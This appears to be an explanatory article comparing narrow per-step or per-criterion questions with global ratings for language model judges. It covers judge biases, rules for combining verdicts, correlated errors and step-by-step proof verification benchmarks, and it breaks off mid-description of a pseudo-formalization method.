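# Narrow questions versus global ratings for language model judges

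## What can a language model judge be asked?

A language model judge is a language model that evaluates a text, usually the output of another language model. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, check mathematical proofs, look for factual errors and supply rewards during training. The simplest request is for a global rating, which is one score or one correct/incorrect verdict on a whole answer. The alternative is a set of narrow questions, each about one step, one factual claim or one criterion. The judge usually answers these with yes or no, and a program combines the verdicts. Developers often split answers up like this to make a judge more careful, but Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found that splitting answers into claims helped somewhat on one dataset and hurt on two others.

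People began using models for this work because the alternatives are crude or expensive. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording a text shares with a reference text. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note that these metrics often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. Human graders notice such qualities, but they are slow and costly. A model judge is cheap enough to run on thousands of answers, can apply criteria written for the task, and can give reasons for its verdict.

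Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) supplied much of the early evidence for using language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench) and collected answers from six chatbots. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then picked the better of two answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81%. Counting ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. The headline result uses the numbers without ties, which leave out more than a third of the votes used to compare GPT-4 with the humans. It also measures agreement with human preferences, and a judge can share those preferences and still miss an error.

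### One solution, six kinds of question

Suppose a model has to simplify the fraction 16/64 and answers in three steps:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. There is a 6 in the numerator and a 6 in the denominator, so cancel them.
3. This leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, since 16 goes into 64 four times, but step 2 is wrong because it cancels digits instead of common factors. The same method would turn 36/64, which equals 9/16, into 3/4. A judge should pass this solution if asked about the answer and fail it if asked about step 2.

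The pattern in this toy example is common. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the earliest error in solutions by open-weight models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of much harder competition problems. Judges may overlook such steps when the final answer is right, which *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) calls "fallacy oversight".

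In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Under the MT-Bench prompt, the judge has to choose the assistant that "answers the user's question better" or declare a tie. The digit-cancelling solution should lose to one that divides both numbers by 16, and it would probably beat one that ends in 1/3. Neither result would show whether step 2 is valid.

For a numerical rating, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, and then to "rate the response on a scale of 1 to 10". One sensible judge could give the 16/64 solution a 9 because its answer is right, while another could give it a 2 because its method is wrong. A yes/no verdict on the whole solution is also a global rating, and it is clearer than a score only if the prompt specifies the standard. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math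 Questions* (2025), the judge decides whether the whole proof is correct, so the 16/64 solution should fail because it cancels digits.

Some prompts include a reference answer. In an MT-Bench test on ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included an answer GPT-4 had worked out independently beforehand. A reference answer of 1/4 would not help with the fraction, because it confirms only the part of the solution that is already right.

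Criteria can go to the judge together or one at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, put the same criteria to judges in four ways:

- One criterion per call: the judge reads the answer and a single requirement, and "either the completion meets the criterion or it does not".
- All criteria in one call: the judge gets the full list and returns true or false for each item.
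- One overall score: the judge gets the full list but returns only the fraction of items met, such as "2/3".
- Pairwise comparison: the judge gets the full list and two answers, and picks the answer that satisfies the list better.

Suppose the two criteria for the fraction are that the final answer is correct and that every operation is valid. Either checklist form should mark one criterion true and the other false. The overall score should be 1/2, which doesn't show which criterion failed.

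*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competition mathematics, uses the instruction "For each step, determine if it is correct or incorrect" to get one verdict per step. The judge replies with a list of yes and no. For the fraction, the right reply is yes, no, no. Step 3 gets a "no" even though it states a true result, because under the benchmark's rules a step that rests on an earlier error is incorrect. In ProcessBench, the judge avoids having to grade such steps because it names only the earliest wrong step, here step 2.

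The practice of asking for one verdict per claim comes from fact-checking long texts, and it usually follows *FActScore* (2023). A language model first splits the text into atomic facts, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) defines as short statements containing a single piece of information. A judge then decides whether the given source supports each statement, and the score is the share of statements that are supported. In the fraction example, "16/64 equals 1/4" would pass. The judge assesses the bad cancellation only if the split produces a separate statement for it, such as "removing the same digit from the top and bottom of a fraction preserves its value". If the split produces only results, the judge finds no error in the solution.

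### How much text, how fine a scale, how many calls

Switching from a 1-to-10 rating to a checklist can simultaneously change the amount of text being judged, the answer scale and the number of calls to the model. If the new judge does better, it is easy to credit the wrong change.

A judge can read more text than its verdict covers. In Hard2Verify, the judge sees the problem and the entire solution while it rules on each step. A judge with a single criterion also reads the whole answer, but assesses only one property of it.

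The answer scale can vary while the text stays the same. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had judges rate texts on scales of 2, 3, 5 and 9 points, and Zhang used three labels (supported, partially supported, unsupported). In one experiment the scale hardly mattered. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had a judge grade security reports, some of which contained planted flaws, against six hand-written checks. The checks took the form of a yes/no list, a single paragraph, or six ratings from 1 to 5 with a pass at 4 or above. The judge passed 96%, 98% and 96% of the correct reports, and caught every flaw in all three formats. (On another dataset the paragraph passed far more correct answers than the list, an effect of how verdicts combine.)

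With a numerical scale, someone has to choose a cut-off. When the same team used a generic 1-to-5 scale and counted only a 5 as a pass, the Claude models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus passed 12.5%, 56% and 79% of the correct reports. Those figures mostly reflect how readily each model gives a 5.

Nor does a narrow question need a call of its own. In Zhang's claim-by-claim design, the judge lists the claims, checks each one against a reference and gives its label, all in a single call. In the other direction, Xu and colleagues collected ten ratings of the same text, shuffling the order of the score options between calls. For the 16/64 solution, with its three steps and two criteria, the forms compare like this:

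| Form of question | What each verdict covers | Answer scale | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | two whole solutions | A, B or tie | 1, or 2 with the order swapped |
| Numerical rating | the whole solution | 1 to 10 | 1 |
| All criteria at once | one criterion | yes/no | 1 |
| One criterion per call | one criterion | yes/no | 2 |
| One verdict per step | one step | yes/no | 1, or 3 if each step gets its own call |
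| One verdict per claim | one claim | supported or not | 1, or one for splitting plus one per claim |

### Measuring a judge

To measure a judge, researchers run it on items whose quality they already know and count its verdicts. Suppose a judge grades 100 solutions, of which 60 are correct and 40 faulty:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions (60) | 54 | 6 |
| Faulty solutions (40) | 20 | 20 |

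The acceptance rate is the share of truly correct items that the judge passes, here 54/60, or 90%. Papers usually call it the true positive rate (TPR). The detection rate is the share of truly faulty items that the judge fails, here 20/40, or 50%, and its usual name is the true negative rate (TNR). Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.50}{0.90 + 0.50} \approx 0.64$$

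The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a judge that passes nearly everything gets a poor score. In Hard2Verify, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the correct steps and caught 14% of the incorrect ones. The plain average of those rates is 56%, but the balanced F1 is 25%. Some papers, including ProcessBench, call this measure "F1", which elsewhere in machine learning usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

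Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 74% in the table, but it depends heavily on how many of the items are flawed. Asgari and colleagues describe a checklist with which the judge passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where nine-tenths of the reports are flawed, and 52% where half are. Test sets with planted errors often consist mostly of flawed items, so a judge that rejects almost everything can score high accuracy on them.

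AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits judges that give scores, because it needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the judge scores a random good item above a random bad one, counting a tie as half. Chance level is 0.5. Suppose three correct solutions get 9, 7 and 6, and two faulty ones get 7 and 3. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a faulty solution, the correct one scores higher in four, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. For a judge that answers only yes or no, AUROC equals the average of the acceptance and detection rates, which is 0.70 for the judge in the table.

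All of these numbers depend on what the label "correct" means. Passing the 16/64 solution raises a judge's acceptance rate if "correct" refers to the final answer, but lowers its detection rate if "correct" requires every step to be valid.

### Three biases

Zheng and colleagues also described and tested the three judge biases that have since drawn the most attention. Their measurements are now out of date because the judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, but later work still builds on their definitions.

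A judge has position bias when its verdict depends on where an option appears in the prompt. To measure this, the team had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The team notes that this test is hard because even people sometimes cannot tell the two answers apart. Xu and colleagues found that position can also matter when there is only one answer to judge, because judges favour certain places in a list of score options.

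A judge with verbosity bias prefers a longer answer when the extra length adds nothing. The researchers tested for this with a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2. More recent judges do not all prefer longer answers, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that a Claude model preferred shorter ones.

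Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to unjustly favour its own output or that of its model family. A strong model that prefers its own answer because it is better does not show this bias. Zheng and colleagues called the effect self-enhancement bias, a term from social psychology, and looked for it by comparing each model's win rate under model judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher win rate, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They left open whether the bias was real because they had little data and could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) has since reported all three biases in recent judges that handle both images and text.

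## How do many small verdicts become one, and how do their errors add up?

A judge that answers narrow questions returns a list of verdicts, and a developer has to choose a rule for turning the list into one result. Suppose an answer meets nine of ten criteria:

| Rule | How it works | Result for nine passes out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average | the share of positive verdicts | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | each criterion counts by its importance | 0.7 if the failed criterion carries 30% of the weight |
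| Threshold | pass if the score reaches a set mark | pass at a mark of 8, fail at a mark of 10 |
| Majority | pass if more than half the verdicts are positive | pass |
| Reject-if-any | fail as soon as one verdict is negative | fail |

Developers often mix these rules. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a strict majority of several judges decides each criterion, and the task passes if the weighted sum of the criteria reaches a threshold. *FinFIRST* (2026), which tests AI search agents on financial questions, reports three scores from the same verdicts: the unweighted share of criteria met, a weighted sum, and the share of questions on which the agent met every criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default way to turn verdicts into a training reward.

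The right rule depends on how much damage one failure does. One invalid step invalidates a proof, so reject-if-any suits proofs. A travel guide that leaves out one useful tip is still decent, so an average suits it better. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes the same choice in training, where a developer can aim for as many correct steps as possible on average, or for the best chance of a solution with no wrong step at all. A model can get most steps right and still produce very few flawless solutions. In Hard2Verify, the competition mathematics benchmark, Pandit and colleagues report that more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

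The rule for combining verdicts can matter a great deal, even when adjusting the weights does not. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reweighted and regrouped the same verdicts on each criterion and found no consistent improvement. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, looked up each citation in three databases and compared three rules for combining the results. Flagging a citation if any database lacked it caught 84% of the bad citations but also flagged 73% of the good ones. Flagging it only if all three lacked it caught 25% of the bad ones and flagged 5% of the good ones, while a majority rule caught 42% and flagged 20%. These lookups were simple title matches, not model verdicts, but combining a judge's verdicts involves the same trade-off.

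### Reject-if-any over the steps of a solution

Suppose a solution has *n* steps. Let *a* be the judge's acceptance rate on good steps and *d* its detection rate on bad ones, and assume for now that its errors on different steps are independent. A sound solution passes only if the judge passes every step:

$$P(\text{sound solution passes}) = a^n$$

A solution with one bad step gets through only if the judge misses that step, with probability 1 − *d*, and also passes the other *n* − 1 steps:

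$$P(\text{flawed solution is caught}) = 1-(1-d)\,a^{n-1}$$

With *a* = 0.98 and *d* = 0.70, this gives:

| Steps | Sound solution passes | Flawed solution fails | Fails only because of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

This judge is wrong about only 2% of good steps, yet it rejects almost two thirds of the sound 50-step solutions. To keep 92% of them, it would need an *a* of 0.92^(1/50), or about 0.998, which is roughly one false alarm in 600 good steps. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) derives the same power law for search programs, where one false alarm can cut off the path to a solution. In such a program, the acceptable false-alarm rate is inversely proportional to the number of checks.

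The last column shows a problem with measuring a step judge by its verdicts on whole answers. The judge flags the bad step 70% of the time at either length. Its detection rate on whole solutions rises from 0.75 to 0.89 only because a longer solution contains more good steps for it to flag by mistake. A judge that never flagged the bad step (*d* = 0) would still reject 63% of the flawed 50-step solutions because of these false alarms.

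Pandit and colleagues reject a whole answer if any step is judged wrong, and they call scoring these whole-answer verdicts "more forgiving" than scoring each step. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B had a balanced F1 of 83% on whole answers and 45% when it had to name the first wrong step. Part of that gap may come from the prompt, which in the second task asked directly for a step number instead of a verdict on every step.

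Whole-answer detection also looks better when a solution has several bad steps, because the judge needs to flag only one of them. With *m* bad steps, the chance of catching the solution is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*m* · *a*^(*n*−*m*). For three bad steps out of ten, the example judge's chance is 0.98. In Hard2Verify, where errors carry into later steps, the 780 wrong steps come from at most 200 solutions, so flawed solutions average at least 3.9 wrong steps each.

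Reject-if-any rejects few good answers when false alarms on individual items are rare. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. The answers were constructed so that the correct verdict on each item was known. The judge wrongly rejected only 0.1% of the items that were present and wrongly accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. With these rates, the formulas predict that it would pass 99% of complete answers and catch 90% of answers with one item missing. But checking whether a short answer contains a given claim is much easier than checking a step in a competition proof.

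### Repeating a global check

The reject-if-any rule can also combine several global checks of the same answer. If each check has acceptance rate *A* and detection rate *D*, then *k* independent checks pass a sound answer with probability *A*^*k* and catch a flawed one with probability 1 − (1 − *D*)^*k*.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, a single check by GPT-5-mini passed about 92% of correct competition proofs, and its balanced F1 implies that it caught about 67% of flawed ones. If a proof had to pass three independent checks with these rates, the checks would pass 0.92³ ≈ 78% of correct proofs and catch 1 − 0.33³ ≈ 96% of flawed ones.

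These numbers look better than the step judge's on 50 steps, but the comparison is loose because the step judge's rates were invented for the example. A global check probably also gets worse as proofs get longer, which the formula leaves out. Whatever the rates, the developer chooses *k*, while the solution's length fixes the number of step verdicts and so the number of chances for a false alarm.

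*Odds Law* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to show how much to trust an answer that passes. Each independent pass multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the share of correct answers that pass divided by the share of flawed answers that pass. Here that ratio is 0.92/0.33, or about 2.8, so three passes multiply the odds by about 22. If half of all proofs are sound, 96% of those that pass three checks should be sound.

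### What correlated errors change

Repeated checks by the same model are not independent, because a judge that misses a subtle error once will probably miss it again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by giving each flawed answer its own probability of passing a check. The first check removes mostly the flawed answers that are easy to catch, so the second catches a smaller share of those that remain.

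If these probabilities follow a Beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) with mean *p*, and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ checks pass}) = \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{ps+j}{s+j}, \qquad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

Using *p* = 0.92 for sound proofs and *p* = 0.33 for flawed ones, three checks give:

| Correlation ρ | Sound proof passes | Flawed proof is caught |
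|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 1 (same verdict every time) | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The more a judge's errors correlate across repeated checks, the less repeating the check helps or harms, until at perfect correlation three checks are no better or worse than one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this correlation by asking the same judge repeatedly to pick the better of two answers. It was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. It may be lower for proofs, since *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* reports steady gains from repeated checks there.

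Assuming that checks err independently can make accepted answers seem much more reliable than they are. In one of Han's calculated examples, half of the answers are correct, a single check passes 30% of the flawed ones, and ρ is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as independence predicts. If the judge always misses the same tenth of the errors, at most 91% of accepted answers will be correct, however many checks they pass.

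Extra checks can do harm when the judge also rejects sound answers. In another of Han's examples, the share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 79% after five checks and drops to 62% after twenty. By then the repeated checks have removed most of the sound answers, while the remaining flawed answers almost always pass. Han tested the theory on simulated data, so the examples show what effects correlation can have but not how common they are.

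The same formula applies to step verdicts, with *n* in place of *k*. False alarms may cluster because a judge that misreads the problem or objects to a notation flags many steps in one solution and none in the next. A correlation of 0.1 between false alarms would raise the share of sound 50-step solutions that pass from 0.36 to 0.71. The share of flawed solutions caught would fall from 0.89 to 0.79, if the judge still flags the bad step 70% of the time whatever its other verdicts. Errors on narrow questions clustered in Zhu's results, where 5 of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

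Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

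Here φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, so choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different errors. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language model judges repeated another model's mistakes more often than expected by chance.

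### Why majority voting behaves differently

Majority voting favors whichever verdict a single check is more likely to give. Adding votes helps when that verdict is right, but if most checks miss an error, it makes the majority more likely to miss it too.

Take an error that each check notices with probability 0.3, and sound proofs that each check passes with probability 0.92. With independent checks:

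| Checks | Rule | Sound proof passes | Hard error is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | single check | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 3 | majority | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 3 | reject-if-any | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 9 | majority | over 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 9 | reject-if-any | 0.47 | 0.96 |

Rejecting an output when any check flags an error catches far more errors than majority voting, because only one check has to detect the error, but it also turns every false alarm into a rejection. Majority voting can miss many errors even when the average detection rate is above one half. A judge with a 67% detection rate may catch the same two thirds of errors every time and almost never catch the rest, and voting will not recover those.

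Measured gains from voting are often small. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* also found almost no change from majority voting on proofs. But in *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. The result agreed with their own annotations on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting can therefore help a lot when a judge is inconsistent but usually right. The agreement figures do not show how much of the gain came from catching more errors and how much from fewer false alarms.

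A developer can also set a threshold between these extremes, such as rejecting an answer when at least a quarter of the checks reject it. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that moving the threshold only trades false alarms against missed errors. More votes gave better estimates of how often the judge would reject each proof, but the gains soon levelled off.

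Their alternative is to have one call propose a specific error and later calls check whether it is real and serious. The system rejects a proof only if the later calls confirm an error. On research-level proofs, the same model had an AUROC of 0.90 when it judged proposed errors and 0.68 when it judged whole solutions. The two figures measure different skills, since confirming an error is a different task from finding one, but they suggest that a judge can filter out many of its own false alarms.

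The step formulas show why this would help with long solutions. If the second check confirms 90% of real errors and only 10% of false alarms, the chance of accepting a sound step rises from 0.98 to 0.998, and the chance of catching a flawed step falls from 0.70 to 0.63. At 50 steps, the judge would pass 0.90 of sound solutions instead of 0.36, and catch 0.66 of flawed ones instead of 0.89. Its balanced F1 would rise from 0.52 to 0.77.

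### Theory on step labels and outcome labels

Most published theory on steps versus outcomes compares how much training data a model needs when it gets feedback on every step with how much it needs when it gets feedback only on the final result. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. Their theorem requires training data that adequately covers the situations the trained model will meet.

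*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that step labels reduce the number of examples needed to train a verifier by a factor of about *n*/ln *n* for *n* steps, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This seems to conflict with the result from Jia and colleagues, but the two are compatible because their theorem allows polynomial factors, and *n*/ln *n* grows more slowly than *n*. Their theorem also assumes that the feedback is correct, so it does not cover a judge that raises false alarms on good steps.

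## Does checking a proof step by step find more errors than grading it whole?

Much of the interest in checking steps comes from work on reward models, which score a model's answers during training or pick the best of several candidates. A reward model can learn from final answers alone (outcome supervision) or from a label on every step (process supervision). The second kind is called a process reward model (PRM). In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems. When used to select the best of many candidate solutions to each test problem, their PRM chose one with the right final answer on 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

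That experiment counted right answers, so it did not measure how well a PRM finds errors. ProcessBench tested this in 2024 by having models identify the earliest wrong step, and the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached a balanced F1 of 78%. Pandit and colleagues measured only 37% for the same model and task on the harder proofs of Hard2Verify. When judging single steps, the model accepted 90% of the correct ones and caught 22% of the wrong ones. One reason may be that PRMs estimate whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, not whether the step is valid. Pandit and colleagues make this point in explaining why PRMs have helped little as training rewards. Such a model might well accept cancelling the sixes in 16/64, since that does lead to the right answer, 1/4.

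### Weak judges pass nearly every step

General-purpose language models can also judge steps, and Hard2Verify tested 23 of them alongside six PRMs. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step proofs. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions are sound throughout, so each one changes a judge's acceptance rate on sound solutions by more than two percentage points.

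Checking a proof step by step does little good if the judge passes nearly every step. When the prompt asked for a verdict on each step, all 23 language models passed between 84% and 98% of the correct steps, but they varied far more in how many wrong steps they caught. GPT-5 caught 79%, gpt-oss-120B 62%, Claude Sonnet 4 44% and Llama-3.3-70B 10%. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it only at a single point, and the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B passed that step without mentioning the gap.

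The team also compared two prompts for finding the first error. The direct prompt asks for the number of the first wrong step. The step-label prompt asks for a verdict on every step, and a program then takes the first "no". Each table entry shows the direct prompt's result before the arrow and the step-label prompt's result after it. In the first two columns, the results after the arrow are derived from the team's published averages.

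| Judge | Sound solutions passed | First error correctly located | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 86% | 63% → 68% | 69.7 → 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% → 81% | 53% → 51% | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52% → 90% | 40% → 42% | 45.3 → 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88% → 98% | 30% → 20% | 45.2 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43% → 90% | 10% → 6% | 16.4 → 10.7 |

Labelling every step led all five judges to pass more sound solutions, but only some of them became better at finding errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points of balanced F1 because it passed 34 of the 42 sound solutions instead of 22, while it located slightly fewer first errors. GPT-5 passed more sound solutions and also located more first errors. Seed-OSS-36B located the first error in only 32 flawed solutions, down from 48.

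The effect on balanced F1 depended largely on how strong the judge was. Eight of the ten judges that did best with the direct prompt improved when they labelled every step, while nine of the other 13 got worse. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling makes a judge inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the judge can follow the mathematics. They recommend trying both prompts on any new judge.

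Having the judge reason longer had a larger and more consistent effect. Raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort lifted its balanced F1 on single steps from 61% to 75%, and gpt-oss-20B rose from 60% to 71%. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort runs of gpt-oss-20B brought almost no gain.

### Repeating, chunking and halving

Both of those prompts ask about steps, so they leave open how step checks compare with a verdict on the whole proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* makes that comparison. Its baseline is a single check of the whole proof. The team then tried three procedures, all of which use the reject-if-any rule:

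- **Simple:** run the whole-proof check several times in parallel.
- **Vertical:** cut the proof into chunks of at most *k* lines and make one call per chunk. Each call sees the whole proof, but the prompt tells the judge to look for errors only in its chunk.
- **Progressive:** check the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, and stop as soon as a round finds an error. With *n* rounds, this takes at most 2^*n* − 1 calls.

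The team ran GPT-5-mini on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, and counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks. The progressive version used three rounds, or at most seven calls, and did not split chunks below six lines.

| Method, with GPT-5-mini | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
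| One whole-proof check | 0.923 | about 0.67 | 0.780 | $0.006 |
| Progressive check | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.849 | $0.014 |
| Twelve whole-proof checks | not given | not given | 0.87 | $0.071 |

The progressive check found many more errors than a single whole-proof check, but it also rejected somewhat more of the proofs labelled correct. It made more calls too, so twelve whole-proof checks are a better comparison. These scored slightly higher than the progressive check but used five times as much compute. With the smaller model Qwen3-30B, the progressive check scored 0.79, twelve whole-proof checks scored 0.77, and a single whole-proof check scored 0.52. Checking smaller pieces therefore took much less compute to find errors, but there is little evidence in these figures that it found errors that repeated reading would have missed.

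If GPT-5-mini's false alarms were independent across the twelve checks, only 38% of correct proofs would pass all of them, and balanced F1 could not exceed 0.55. The measured balanced F1 was 0.87, so the false alarms cluster on the same few proofs.

The team then had Gemini 3 Pro solve the six problems of IMO 2025, using each method to decide when a proof needed more work. The proofs earned 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve whole-proof checks per round, and 22 with progressive checks, which also used a quarter fewer tokens. Problem 1 accounts for four of the five points between the two methods, so this is weak evidence that progressive checking is better.

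### Comparing methods at the same acceptance rate

Methods that differ in both acceptance rate and detection rate are hard to compare, so Nie and colleagues fix how many sound solutions a method may reject. Their system, OSVerify, also splits a proof in half, and keeps splitting the pieces until they are too small to divide or a set depth is reached. At every level, a model that can see the whole solution looks for possible errors in each piece. A separate model call then checks each proposed error, as described earlier, and classes it as not real, minor or serious.

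The baseline here is a vote among repeated whole-proof verdicts, with the cut-off chosen to reject as many flawed solutions as possible. If each method may reject at most 5% of the sound solutions, the shares of flawed solutions caught are:

| Proofs | gpt-oss-120B, voting | gpt-oss-120B, OSVerify | GPT-5-mini, voting | GPT-5-mini, OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 38% | 70% | 58% | 83% |
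| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 36% | 58% | 43% | 60% |

These differences matter when sound proofs are rare. Suppose one candidate proof in 20 is sound and an expert reads every proof that passes. At the Putnam100 rates for gpt-oss-120B, the expert would read about 13 proofs to find one sound proof after voting, and about 7 after OSVerify. Training the model that checks proposed errors raised its detection rate to 90% at the same limit, which would reduce the number to about 3.

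The comparison is stronger than most because both methods have the same limit on false alarms. But the cut-offs come from the test results. Hard2Verify also has only 42 sound solutions, so a 5% limit allows two false rejections. OSVerify combines splitting with a second opinion on each error, so the table doesn't show how much splitting contributes. When GPT-5-mini judged Hard2Verify, voting on whole proofs came within three points of the full system.

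### When the labels are wrong

Some false alarms turn out to be correct. The team behind *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* reread proofs that the labels called correct and the progressive check had rejected. They sorted the objections into critical errors that the graders had missed, minor slips, and nonsense:

| Judge | Proofs reread | Critical error | Minor slip | Nonsense |
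|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms point to real errors, it accepts about 92% of truly sound proofs, not the measured 86%. So for strong judges, stricter checking rejects fewer sound proofs than it appears to, because some proofs labeled sound in the test set contain errors. Qwen3-30B really does reject sound proofs, since nearly all of its sampled objections were baseless.

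The review is biased in the judge's favor because the team reread only proofs that the judge had rejected but the labels marked correct. Wrong labels can also make a judge look better than it is, for instance when the judge and the graders both pass a flawed proof, and the team would not have found such cases. The team also did not reread the false alarms from the single whole-proof check, which might need the same correction. A developer can still test a new judge in a similar way, by reading 20 of its objections to supposedly correct proofs and counting how many are valid.

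### Is it the splitting that helps?

Fixed chunks can cut an argument in the wrong place, and a step in a proof often relies on definitions from several pages earlier. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite the proof before anyone checks it. The rewritten proof consists of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary mathematical language. The method then works as follows:

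1. A model translates the proof into blocks, and further calls compare each block with the original.
2. A judge checks each block separately. It sees the block's premises, conclusion and argument, plus the statements of any earlier results that the block uses, and assumes that those results are true.
3. Another call, the calibrator, reads all the objections and decides which ones count.
4. The whole process runs several times, and an error found in any run stands.

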